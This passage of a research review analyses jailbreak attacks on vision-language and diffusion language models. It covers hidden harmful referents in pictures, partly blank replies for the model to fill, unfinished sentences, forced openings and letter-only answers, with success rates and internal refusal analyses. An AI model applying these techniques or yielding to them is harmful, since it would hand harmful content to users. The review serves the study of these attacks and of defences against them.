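A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence of inference is that the harmful word was still readable in the picture. To make each HADES item, Li, Guo and colleagues took the harmful keyword out of the written request, printed it in the picture and placed an image of the subject next to it. Sima and colleagues covered part of the image but left the printed word visible. This is like writing "lock pick" across the top of the photograph of the man at the door. A model that named the tool would be decoding the text rather than completing the picture.

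The printed word was there with and without the cover, so it can't explain the rise in success. But because the word was there, the rise is not evidence that the models worked out what the cover hid.

It is also unclear which way the printed word pushed the results. It made the subject easier to identify, but it may also have triggered refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten open models a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in a picture. Some pictures showed a harmful activity, and others showed a harmful request in writing. All ten models refused the written requests more often. For example, InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the written requests and 57.8% of the pictured activities, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 61.7% and 10.4%.

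Words in a picture still seem to trigger refusals less reliably than words in the request. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), three models received the same harmful instructions as ordinary text and as text inside an image, along with a written safety reminder. LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate was 0% for the ordinary text and 51.5% for the images, and the other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Hiding the printed word as well in the covering study would therefore remove both a clue to the covered content and a possible trigger for refusal, so the success rate could be higher or lower.

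### Replacing the object or the word

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, avoided this problem by removing the harmful words altogether. They began with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and replaced up to four key terms in each with placeholders. Pictures then had to supply the meaning, in one of three ways:

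- In object replacement, an image generator drew a scene containing the harmful object and then swapped the object for something like a banana, leaving the surroundings as they were.
- In text replacement, the key term had been part of a book cover, film poster or sign, and the researchers changed only the lettering.
- In the riddles, two rows of pictures illustrated a relationship, and the model had to complete a third row.

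The researchers told the models to work out what each placeholder stood for and then answer. They did not say what the banana had replaced, so the replaced items are hidden referents in the full sense.

Each test had a text version. Those for the two replacement tests used sentences in which a harmless word replaced the harmful one, and those for the riddles used the same kind of analogy in words. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of five tries succeeded. A riddle request counts as a success if any of several combinations of riddles worked, so the riddle figures should be compared only with each other.

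| Model | Replaced word in sentences | Replaced object in pictures | Replaced text in pictures | Riddle in words | Riddle in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | not given | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
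| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

These models are newer than the ones in the covering study, though they now have successors too. All six sometimes supplied harmful content about something that appeared in neither the request nor the pictures. The rates ranged from 4.1% to 58.1% for the replaced pictures.

The results only partly support Azulay and colleagues' view that safety training on text fails to carry over to pictures. Pictures with replaced objects worked better than sentences with replaced words for three models and worse for the other three. Pictures with replaced text worked better than those sentences for four of the six. Riddles worked better in words than in pictures for every model tested on both. Some of the comparisons depend on the number of tries. With a single try, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 3.6% of the requests with replaced text in pictures and 6.1%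 of those with replaced words in sentences, which reverses the order in the table.

The gap is clearest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where both kinds of picture succeeded more than twice as often as the sentences. However, the paper's main text counts only full answers as successes, but its appendix on replaced text counts partial answers too. About a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to the sentences were partial answers, so the lead of replaced text over the sentences could shrink a good deal if the two were scored by different rules.

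Adding even a blank picture can also change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, because five of the models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The blank image made models clearly more likely to refuse in 10 settings and less likely in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. A study that compares pictures with text therefore needs a control that pairs the text with a blank image, which the replacement study lacks.

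Zhang, Feng and colleagues present this as a refutation of Li, Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request rather than the image. The two findings conflict less than this suggests. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose harmful requests that models already refused very often in plain text, so refusals could not rise much. The text can also matter most for what a model refuses while the presence of an image makes the model stricter or looser overall.

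### What the replacement study leaves open

The study doesn't report how often models answer its 159 requests when asked directly, and some are mild enough that a model might answer them anyway, such as requests for tools that collect email addresses from websites or instructions on making a truck blow black smoke. The results by category also suggest this. GPT-5.2 gave full answers to 17 of the 148 requests in the object test, and 10 of those answers were in the misinformation category, which includes requests for persuasive articles. It answered none of the 17 requests in the category that covers chemical and biological weapons and similar harms. If GPT-5.2 would have written most of those articles when asked openly, replacing the objects had very little effect.

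Removing the key terms from a request doesn't always remove its meaning. One request still mentioned getting something past airport security after both of its key terms were removed. A model could guess what was missing from that sentence without the pictures, much as the models in VLSBench could judge many image-and-text pairs from the words alone. Testing models on the same sentences without pictures would show how often this happens.

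A fourth test in the study used a cipher. The pictures contained a key giving the word for each symbol, so the model only had to decode the request. Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.5% of the requests in this form, against 52.0% with replaced objects, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 40.9%, against 4.1%. These two models were more vulnerable to a new way of writing the request than to having to infer part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 14.5% of the cipher requests but 45.6% of those with replaced objects, so resistance to one form evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

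### Failing to understand and refusing

Azulay and colleagues had three AI judges sort every reply into refusals, misunderstandings, partial answers and full answers, so their results distinguish models that refused from models that didn't understand the pictures.

Across the two kinds of replaced picture, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 72% to 83% of the time and misunderstood 13% to 20% of the time. The two Qwen models refused only 2% to 16% of the time. They look moderately safe in the table largely because they misunderstood 45% to 64% of the time.

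With misunderstandings left out, the share of replies that were full answers roughly shows how often a model answers once it has inferred the hidden part. That share was 52% to 83% for the Qwen models and 4% to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The estimate is rough because Haiku may have refused some requests for looking suspicious, without inferring the hidden part. The judges also disagreed on 15.7% of replies, most often over whether a reply was a misunderstanding or a full answer.

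Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood 70.4% of its tries at picture riddles, but only 38.1% of its tries at riddles in words. Full answers were more common with words (33.8% of tries, against 16.7% with pictures), and so were refusals (27.1%, against 12.4%). Among the tries it did not misunderstand, the share of full answers was almost the same, at 55% for words and 56% for pictures. Riddles in words drew more full answers because the model solved more of them, and there was no sign that pictures got past its safeguards more easily.

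The premise that refusals depend on what the input shows or states is too strong as a general rule, given the rise in refusals. No row of a riddle shows anything harmful, so if the model refused more often when it solved more riddles, some of its refusals must have been responses to what it had inferred. Such refusals are unreliable, though, because the model still answered many riddles in full.

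Azulay and colleagues warn that these attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures. The Qwen figures support this. If Qwen3-VL-235B understood picture riddles as well as written ones and were otherwise unchanged, it would answer about twice as many picture riddles. Developers can offset this only by making the model refuse more of what it infers.

### Why a model might infer the harm and still answer

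A possible explanation is that a model works out the dangerous meaning without triggering the processing that produces refusals. Azulay and colleagues looked for signs of this inside two of the Qwen models.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and the model turns the numbers from the last layer into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies this final conversion to earlier layers, to see which words the model is leaning towards along the way. If $h_l$ stands for the numbers at layer *l*, and *W* and *b* are the model's own conversion, the probability of word *w* at that layer is

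$$p_l(w)=\text{softmax}(Wh_l+b)_w$$

The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B 20 pictures of dangerous objects, and the same 20 pictures with the objects replaced by harmless ones, and asked it to name the object in one word. In the edited pictures, harmless words such as "banana" were strongest in the early layers. In the later layers, words such as "weapon" stayed high while the harmless words dropped, then recovered in the last layer. When the researchers mapped the words onto the picture, "banana" was strongest over the banana, while "weapon" was often strongest over the surrounding scene. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the model filled in the missing object from context.

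For refusals they used the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. They averaged the model's internal numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction":

$$r=\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then measured how closely the model's state lined up with *r* just before it began to answer. The match was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful pictures and much weaker for pictures with the object replaced. They tentatively suggest that the model infers the danger after it checks for harm.

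This evidence doesn't fully connect the dangerous words to the weak refusal signal, because they turned up in different models and the object-naming task was not the attack. Qwen3-VL-32B also misunderstood 45% to 63% of the replaced pictures, so its refusal signal may have been low partly because it often hadn't inferred anything dangerous. The signal was just as low when the replacement was in text, which fits the view that refusals depend mainly on explicit content but gives no reason to think pictures are special.

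Other studies support the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, although in all of them the content was in plain view. *Minionese* (2026) describes work on text models showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), three vision-language models declined to answer questions about pictures. Suppressing their refusal-related activity restored answers that mostly matched the picture, so the models had kept the visual information. Li, Zhang and colleagues found between 48 and 130 individual units per model that drove refusals of harmful text. Silencing these units also cut refusals of harmful pictures by about 20 points on average, and a search for similar units specific to pictures found at most nine. Refusals of pictures seem to depend heavily on mechanisms that the models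 use for text.

### Whether interpreting first is what does the damage

A simpler explanation is that the instruction to interpret the picture first accounts for most of the effect. In the covering study, a reasoning instruction alone always worked better than covering alone. In early trials of the replacement study, models that weren't given the instruction misunderstood much more often, and many just described the picture. The instruction may also make refusal less likely, because a model that starts by solving a harmless-looking puzzle may be committed to answering before it has spelled out what the answer is about. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that in three of five models a blank image had already shifted the refusal signal before the answer began, which suggests that much of the decision comes early.

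However, asking a model to interpret what it sees can also make it much safer. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, tested six open models on harmful videos. The models identified the videos' main features with 81% to 96% accuracy, yet they gave harmful answers 48.3% of the time on average when the accompanying question sounded harmless, compared with 35.8% when it was openly harmful. When the researchers told the models to summarise what the video showed and consider this when deciding whether answering was safe, harmful answers fell to 0.8%.

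Part of that fall must come from the reminder about safety. Even so, the result shows that putting a picture into words first is not dangerous in itself. In the two attack studies, the models went straight from interpreting the picture to carrying out the request. In the video study, they had to make a safety decision in between, when the harmful content was already in writing, the form that models refuse most reliably. This explanation would be easy to test on hidden referents by giving the same model the same replaced pictures with and without the safety decision.

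## Sentences and documents with blanks for the model to fill

In the picture studies, a model had to work out what a request was about before it could answer. With text, a user can ask openly for something harmful and supply a partly blank reply for the model to fill in. In 2025, researchers found that two diffusion language models that refused every request in a standard test set would answer most of them in this form. It is hard to say why, because the fixed text around the blanks gives the model context to infer from but also takes up the place where a refusal would normally go.

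### How a diffusion model fills a blank

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, a paper on defending these models, explain how they learn. For each training text, the software picks a share λ at random between 0 and 1, and blanks out each token with probability λ. The model predicts the missing tokens, and training adjusts it to lower

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\in M}\log q(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

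As before, *M* is the set of blanks and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its blanks, and *q* is the probability the model gives to the original token. Dividing by λ stops texts with more blanks from dominating. A text of 100 tokens has about 90 blanks when λ is 0.9 and about 10 when λ is 0.1, but both have a weight of about 100 after the division. Because λ can take any value, the model trains on nearly complete texts as often as on nearly empty ones, so a half-finished document from a user looks much like its training material.

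At each step of writing a reply, the model predicts a token for every blank and keeps some of the predictions. Later steps copy any token already in place. According to *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), LLaDA and Dream, the two open models in most of the studies below, differ in this process only in how they choose which predictions to keep.

If the user supplies part of the reply, the model follows the same steps with fewer blanks. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, write the probability of a finished document *y*, given an input *p* that contains blanks, as

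$$P(y\mid p)=\prod_{t\in M}P(y_t\mid p_{\setminus t})\cdot\prod_{t\notin M}\mathbf{1}[y_t=p_t]$$

The first product is the earlier formula for filling blanks. The second product, over the fixed tokens, is 1 if the document keeps them all and 0 otherwise. A reply that replaces the whole document with a refusal therefore has zero probability.

Take a line from a bread recipe: "Leave the dough in the [blank] for one [blank], then bake it." The words after the blanks matter, because "then bake it" makes "oven" an unlikely choice for the first one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "kitchen" 60% and "fridge" 40% for the first blank, and "hour" 60% and "night" 40% for the second. Dough rises in an hour in a warm kitchen or overnight in a fridge, so only two of the four combinations make sense. If the model fills both blanks at once, it draws each word without knowing the other,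 and the chance of a sensible pair is

$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.4=0.52$$

If the model fills in "kitchen" first and then predicts again, "hour" becomes almost certain. This is why the models work in several steps, although filling in many tokens per step is faster.

The example also leaves the model little room to refuse. If bread were a forbidden subject, the model would have to decline in two one-word blanks, inside a sentence written as if it had already agreed to help.

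Fixed text can be very useful for harmless tasks. *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling* (Lee, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives the example of a driver who has covered 100 miles on 4 gallons and asks how far she can go on a 12-gallon tank. When the model wrote its whole reply in parallel with no fixed text, it repeated itself and got the answer wrong. When the reply already contained a few headings, the model filled in 25 miles per gallon and then 300 miles. On a standard set of school maths problems, simple headings raised the score of one version of Dream from 8.9% to 24.9%. More detailed headings, combined with blanks that could grow, raised it to 44.6%. When the prompt told the model how to structure its answer instead, the score was 8.8%.

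Yusuf and colleagues also describe newer diffusion models that have no blank token and can change any token at any step. Such a model could overwrite a user's fixed text unless the software held it in place. The diffusion results below all come from models with blanks.

### A harmful request in plain view

Wen and colleagues made the clearest comparison between direct requests and replies with blanks to fill. In their method, DIJA, they had an AI model write a partly blank reply to each harmful request, then gave both to four diffusion models. AI judges scored the attacks on two standard sets of harmful requests, and the table shows the success rates in per cent.

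| Model | JailbreakBench, direct | JailbreakBench, blanks | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench, blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.0 | 81.0 | 17.7 | 55.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1.0 | 79.0 | 16.7 | 56.8 |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 57.5 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 33.0 | 79.0 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

On JailbreakBench, LLaDA-Instruct and Dream-Instruct refused every direct request. With blanks, they gave harmful answers to 81% and 90%.

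Wen and colleagues did not reword, disguise or remove any part of the harmful request, so only the answer was hidden. The models can't have missed what the request was about, whereas the Qwen models often did with replaced pictures. This also weakens the premise that refusals depend on what the input shows or states, because the input stated the same harmful request both times and the models refused it only when it stood alone.

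Other researchers have found large effects with the same method. On HarmBench, Jeung and colleagues measured a rise from 14.6% to 82.9% for LLaDA and from 0.2% to 84.4% for Dream. Yusuf and colleagues measured 82.0% for Dream on 100 HarmBench requests. These rates are well above the 55.5% and 57.5% that Wen and colleagues found, so the size of the effect depends on the details of the test.

The choice of judge matters even more than usual when a document is partly prewritten. A search for stock refusal phrases counted 96.3% of LLaDA-Instruct's HarmBench replies as successful attacks, against 55.5% for the AI judge, because a document with filled blanks rarely contains an apology even when it is useless. AI judges can also disagree with each other. When Yusuf and colleagues applied a published defence to Dream, one AI judge rated 33.3% of the complete documents harmful and another rated 84.0%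 of the same documents harmful. The defence had also made the text far less fluent, and the documents included fixed text that Dream had not written. These problems do not account for a rise from 0% to 90%, but they mean that small differences between such rates show little.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the blanks, because the partly blank reply adds headings and connecting phrases that the direct request lacks. A fairer control would describe the same structure in the prompt and let the model write freely, as Lee and colleagues did for maths. Wen and colleagues' main comparison has no such control, but it includes ReNeLLM, an older attack that rewrites the request and sets it in a harmless-looking scenario without prefilling the model's reply. On JailbreakBench, ReNeLLM succeeded 80% of the time on LLaDA-Instruct, practically the same as the blanks, but only 11.5% of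 the time on Dream-Instruct. LLaDA-Instruct was evidently easy to jailbreak even without blanks, so the Dream-Instruct results are much better evidence that blanks have an effect of their own.

### The 2026 retest

In *MASKFORGE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran DIJA on five models, including the newer LLaDA-2.0-mini. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent. They should be compared only with each other, because Wen and colleagues used a different judge.

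| Test set | LLaDA-Instruct, direct | LLaDA-Instruct, blanks | LLaDA-2.0-mini, direct | LLaDA-2.0-mini, blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.2 | 75.8 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.6 | 83.1 | 0.3 | 32.9 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| AdvBench | 0.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

On HarmBench, using blanks raised the share of requests that the newer model answered by only 1.6 percentage points, or about three requests out of 200. On the other three sets, the model refused nearly every direct request but answered 15% to 33% of them when they were rewritten with blanks to fill.

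HarmBench stands out because the newer model already answered about a fifth of its requests when asked directly. Some of those may be requests that the model doesn't treat as harmful. The blanks seem to have got the model to answer hardly any of the HarmBench requests that it does refuse. It is unclear why they worked for about a third on StrongREJECT. A reader who saw only the HarmBench row would conclude that the developers had fixed the problem, but the StrongREJECT row suggests that they had not.

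The same judge also scored how harmful each reply was, from 1 to 5. On JailbreakBench, LLaDA-2.0-mini averaged 3.34 with blanks and 1.03 when asked directly. Only 29% of replies counted as successes, so an average that high suggests that many of the others were partial answers. Ma and colleagues likewise found that models often go along with a request under DIJA but give no usable detail.

They attribute the lower rates on LLaDA-2.0-mini to better safety training, which removed the weaknesses that a fixed method relies on. Their own method, which looks for a new arrangement of text and blanks for each request, still succeeded on 74% to 79% of requests across the four sets. The newer model resists a fixed arrangement of blanks much better than its predecessor, but it still fills in harmful answers when the arrangement suits the request.

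### Inference from context or a fixed format

Wen and colleagues give two reasons why the models fill in harmful answers. The models read the text on both sides of a blank and supply whatever fits, even if it is harmful, and they fill many blanks in parallel, so they have no chance to stop partway. A third, simpler possibility is that the fixed text occupies the places where a refusal would go, and a gap in the middle of a procedure has no room for one.

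Jeung and colleagues' results allow a rough test because they also tried a forced opening, in which the user fixes only the first words of the reply and the model writes the rest, with no later text to infer from. The table gives success rates on HarmBench in per cent.

| Model | Direct request | Forced opening | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 | 69.6 | 82.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
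| Dream | 0.2 | 64.0 | 84.4 |

The forced opening alone produced about four-fifths of the full rise for LLaDA and three-quarters for Dream. Text after the gap can account for at most the remaining 13 to 20 points, and probably less, because the two methods differ in other ways. This favours the fixed format as an explanation over inference from the text on both sides of the gap. But a forced opening is also context, and a model that has apparently begun to agree may infer that agreement should follow.

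Parallel filling looks less important. Jeung and colleagues had the models fill the blanks in five different orders, including strictly left to right and at random. DIJA's success rate stayed between 76.9% and 84.4% for LLaDA and between 80.6% and 87.5% for Dream. If the usual filling order had kept the models from stopping, filling left to right should have helped them stop, but it didn't. However, the test didn't vary the number of blanks filled per step.

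A further measurement shows when safety training has its effect. Jeung and colleagues took 150 harmful requests with harmful answers and revealed each answer a token at a time. At each step they compared the predictions of the safety-trained model with those of the original model it came from, using

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\text{trained}}\,\|\,q_{\text{base}})=\sum_{w}q_{\text{trained}}(w)\,\log\frac{q_{\text{trained}}(w)}{q_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

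where the sum runs over all possible tokens *w*. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. It was large for the first few steps and then fell quickly. After that, the safety-trained model predicted much the same harmful text as the model without the training.

The same thing happened when the tokens appeared in random order. The simplest version of the format explanation, in which a refusal fails because someone has already filled the first few positions in the reply, doesn't easily account for this. In random order, the first tokens to appear can land anywhere, so the opening may still be blank. How much of the harmful answer is already there seems to matter instead. The more of it the model can see, the more strongly the context suggests the rest, so this result gives some support to the inference explanation.

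*Lost in Diffusion* (2026), a study of factual errors unrelated to safety, describes the same pressure to fit. It contrasts autoregressive models, which only have to continue what came before, with diffusion models, which have to make the whole sequence consistent. When separately written parts did not fit together, the diffusion models sometimes ended the text abruptly or inserted stray separators. So a model under pressure to fit a blank to its surroundings may stop abruptly instead of inferring something sensible, and a careless judge could mistake this for caution.

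If the format prevents the model from refusing, adding a place to refuse should bring refusals back. Lee and colleagues tested this on two harmful requests, using a reply with separate slots for a draft, a safety check and a final answer. The model refused both requests in the final slot. When the researchers instead put the same three stages in the prompt as an instruction, the model answered both. These are only two examples, and in one of them the model had already answered the question in the draft slot, so the final refusal was not much use.

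Retraining provides better evidence. Jeung and colleagues taught the models to put an end-of-text marker into any blank in a harmful answer, which gave them a refusal that fits a blank of any size. DIJA's success rate fell to 1.3% for LLaDA and 0.0% for Dream. Ordinary training in whole-sentence refusals had barely helped, leaving the rates at 79.6% and 85.4% respectively. Ma and colleagues still measured 26% on their own retrained copy of Dream. Evidently, the models could learn to tell from the context that a blank called for harmful content.

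Safety reminders in the prompt have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues found that a reminder did not significantly change DIJA's success, as one would expect if the model had no room in its output to act on it. Ma and colleagues found that reminders consistently made DIJA less successful. In the earlier study of harmful videos, a reminder cut harmful answers almost to zero, but the model in that study could write out a safety decision before it answered.

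### Unfinished sentences

Autoregressive models have no special blanks, so if they also answer when the form of the reply makes refusing awkward, the cause can't be specific to diffusion models.

ArtPrompt and SATA, two earlier attacks from 2024 that Wen and colleagues cite, masked harmful words in the request. ArtPrompt supplied the missing word as a drawing made of keyboard characters, so it is a case of decoding. SATA linked the masked word to a simple side task. Both hid what the request referred to but left the model free to begin its reply with a refusal, so they belong with the replaced pictures and can't show whether a fixed format matters.

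Kim, Park and Choi (2026) study a case much closer to a hidden answer in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They compared 210 complete harmful questions with versions that broke off mid-sentence, using six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every model gave harmful content more often when the sentence was unfinished, though the more recent models gave it less often for both versions.

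The model still refused, but usually only after it had finished the sentence, by which time it had often written something harmful. When the researchers also discouraged it from ending the sentence, the refusal came even later. This fits the format explanation well, since "I can't help with that" is natural at the start of a new sentence but would be a very odd way to complete someone else's.

An experiment on the internals of two of the smaller models supports this. Kim and colleagues identified units whose activity correlated with the end of a sentence, and amplified them. Moderate amplification made the models refuse sooner and write less harmful content, but stronger amplification made them refuse less and drift into unrelated text. The units had no obvious connection to harm, so making it easier to end a sentence was apparently enough to make refusing easier.

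An unfinished sentence does not always help an attacker, however. Kim and colleagues tried nine kinds, and the success rates varied widely. Two kinds, one that introduced a hypothesis and one that introduced a correction, did worse than the complete question. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction prompts the model to reconsider what came before. That is a guess, but the result does show that the opening has to lead towards a harmful answer.

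They also counted a reply as a success if the judge gave it any harmfulness score above zero, so one harmful clause followed by a full refusal would pass. One of the six models was a base version of Llama with no refusal training. In the example they print, it responded to the complete question by ending the text immediately. Such a model has no refusal to get past, and an unfinished sentence gives it something to continue.

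Some commercial services also allow forced openings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It warns specifically about services that let users write the start of the model's reply or that offer plain text completion instead of chat. Diffusion services may raise the same issue, since Ma and colleagues note that commercial ones already let customers define a form with slots for the model to fill.

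### Questions that allow only a letter

The blank and unfinished-sentence studies all change the context and the format together. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and made open versions by removing the options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small autoregressive models, refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused when open. In multiple-choice form, they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest, so the refusals were not due to a lack of knowledge.

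The change also depended on telling the model to reply with only a letter. For 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the researchers measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", a word that opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers. With the options shown and no instruction about the form of the reply, the probability was about 0.5. Telling the model that it was taking a multiple-choice test left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52, while telling it to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. The questions and options were the same each time and nothing was hidden, so the model had no missing content to infer.

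Changing only the permitted form of the reply removed most signs of refusal. This is the strongest evidence for the format explanation, and the picture studies lacked this kind of control.

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama. They measured how closely its internal state matched a refusal direction, calculated much as in the picture study. For questions it usually refused, the match was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and under 0.04 in the multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 they found for harmless prompts. The refusal signal hardly formed in the multiple-choice form, so Llama seems not to have reached the point of refusing and then answered anyway.

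They then disabled the ten components that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling ten random components did not change it. So choosing a letter competes with refusing, but those components account for only a small part of the drop in refusals, because the probability was about 50% without the letter instruction. The same operation did not bring refusals back in Qwen.

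A tighter format also does not always reduce refusals. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful and none let the model decline. Some models that refused the open question chose or defended a harmful option. But on questions written by people, success usually peaked at a middle level of constraint and fell when the choice was tighter. On a set of Chinese questions written by an AI model, this drop shrank or disappeared. The drop suggests that the lack of room to refuse does not fully explain why models give harmful answers in this format.

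Picking a letter also requires much less of the model than filling a blank. The correct answer is already on the page, and the model adds at most two bits of information by pointing to it. The letter study can therefore explain why a refusal fails to appear, but not where the harmful text in a filled blank comes from. LLaDA and Dream had to produce that text themselves, from the request, the surrounding words and what they had learned in training. When the answer is hidden, the evidence suggests that the fixed format is the main reason the model doesn't refuse, and that the model then infers what to write from context.

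## Whether models' completions follow the perceptual predictions

A model that fills a blank has to infer what belongs there, but it may not do so the way people complete a covered shape. The five predictions from perception research depend on the two processes being alike. Tests with harmless pictures suggest that they are only partly alike, because models have a lot of information about what hidden things are usually like but are poor at completing plain shapes.

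### Do models complete hidden objects?

People who see a photograph of a drinking glass assume it has a back. *Bridging Perception and Language* (Watahiki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 122 questions about hidden parts like this one. Each question showed a picture with two descriptions, and the model had to pick the one that completed the hidden part correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 93% of the time and GPT-4o 89%, against an average of 94% for people. But when the researchers replaced every picture with a blank image, Claude still scored 91% and GPT-4o 77%. Both models could usually choose the right description without the picture, from what they knew about things like glasses and horses.

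That knowledge is less useful for abstract shapes. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compares GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with healthy adults on 51 vision tests. On average, the models were slightly better than people at recognising objects. But all three scored below chance at matching partly covered shapes and shapes with hidden contours, though the hidden-contour test had only five items. This suggests that the models consistently chose the wrong shape, perhaps because it resembled the visible fragment. People tend to see the completed shape and have trouble seeing just the fragment.

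Models also struggle to continue a pattern behind a cover. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, put a black box over part of a regular arrangement of objects and asked four models how many there were in total. They measured the error as

$$\text{error}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{|t_k-m_k|}{t_k+m_k}$$

where *n* is the number of pictures, $t_k$ the true count in picture *k* and $m_k$ the model's answer. In one photograph of bread rolls, GPT-4o assumed a four-by-four grid and answered 16 when there were 20, an error of 4/36, or about 11%. On a sample of 100 covered photographs, its average error was 14.1%, compared with 3.8% for people.

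Much of this difficulty was with counting rather than completion. Over the full set of photographs, GPT-4o's error was 13.3% with nothing covered and 14.8% with the box. The box made more difference on simple drawings, where it raised the error from 5.9% to 9.7%. Errors generally grew with the number of hidden objects and depended less on the total number. A specialised counting program that ignores hidden objects still beat all four models on covered photographs. *Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) adds that continuing a pattern may be less reliable in natural scenes with irregular arrangements, which describes most photographs a user might cover.

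All these models date from 2024. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on fresh drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a control drawing without the features that produce it. For figures with a yes-or-no question, the effect of the illusion itself is

$$\Delta=P(\text{reports it}\mid\text{illusion})-P(\text{reports it}\mid\text{control})$$

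In the control for the Kanizsa triangle, the wedges in the disks faced outward, so a person would see no bright triangle. The models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of the control trials. When asked a plain question, Sonnet 5.5 reported a triangle less often for the real figure than for the control (Δ = −0.37 or −0.45, depending on whether it could reason before answering). It seems to have recognised a well-known arrangement of disks and given the answer usually associated with it.

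The Ehrenstein figure, in which lines stop short of a common centre and people see a bright disk there, gave a different result. Sonnet's Δ was 0.80 or higher, so its answer depended on the drawing. Haiku 5.5 showed no such effect when asked the same plain question. A model can therefore respond as people do to one illusory shape but not to another, and a correct answer about a well-known figure is weak evidence of completion.

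Image generators have to draw the hidden part, which makes their mistakes easier to see. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (Yun and Yang, 2026) reports that plain inpainting with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, often draws the wrong object when a cover hides an important part. For heavily covered objects, Yun and Yang had GPT-4o estimate how far the object extended and describe what was missing. For the others, they assumed that the object extended slightly beyond its visible part. Their method improved segmentation (marking out the whole object) by 5.49% and recognition by 2.92% compared with earlier completion methods. The gain in recognition was 0.3 points when the visible part was in one piece and 5.5 points when the cover had split it into several.

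The description contributed less than the estimate of size. On one dataset, Yun and Yang measured the overlap between the drawn object and the true one as a percentage of the total area they covered. Plain inpainting scored 74.8%. Shrinking the hole to fit the estimated object raised the score to 85.6%, adding the description left it unchanged, and trying several sizes raised it to 86.3%. When the hole is much larger than the hidden object, the generator can fill the extra space with something else.

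The 2024 models had learned a great deal about objects but failed on simple outlines, which is nearly the reverse of the order in which people develop. Four-month-old infants complete some simple outlines before they can know much about objects. This difference is another reason to rely on the findings about photographs and sentences rather than the exact rules about edges.

### How much is hidden

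The first prediction was that success would rise and then fall as more was covered. The clearest support comes from the study of covered pictures, in which Sima and colleagues repeated their attack with a smaller and a larger cover. Every version included the instruction to infer the covered part first. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Cover | LLaVA-CoT, self-harm | LLaVA-CoT, animal abuse | MM-EUREKA-Qwen, self-harm | MM-EUREKA-Qwen, animal abuse |
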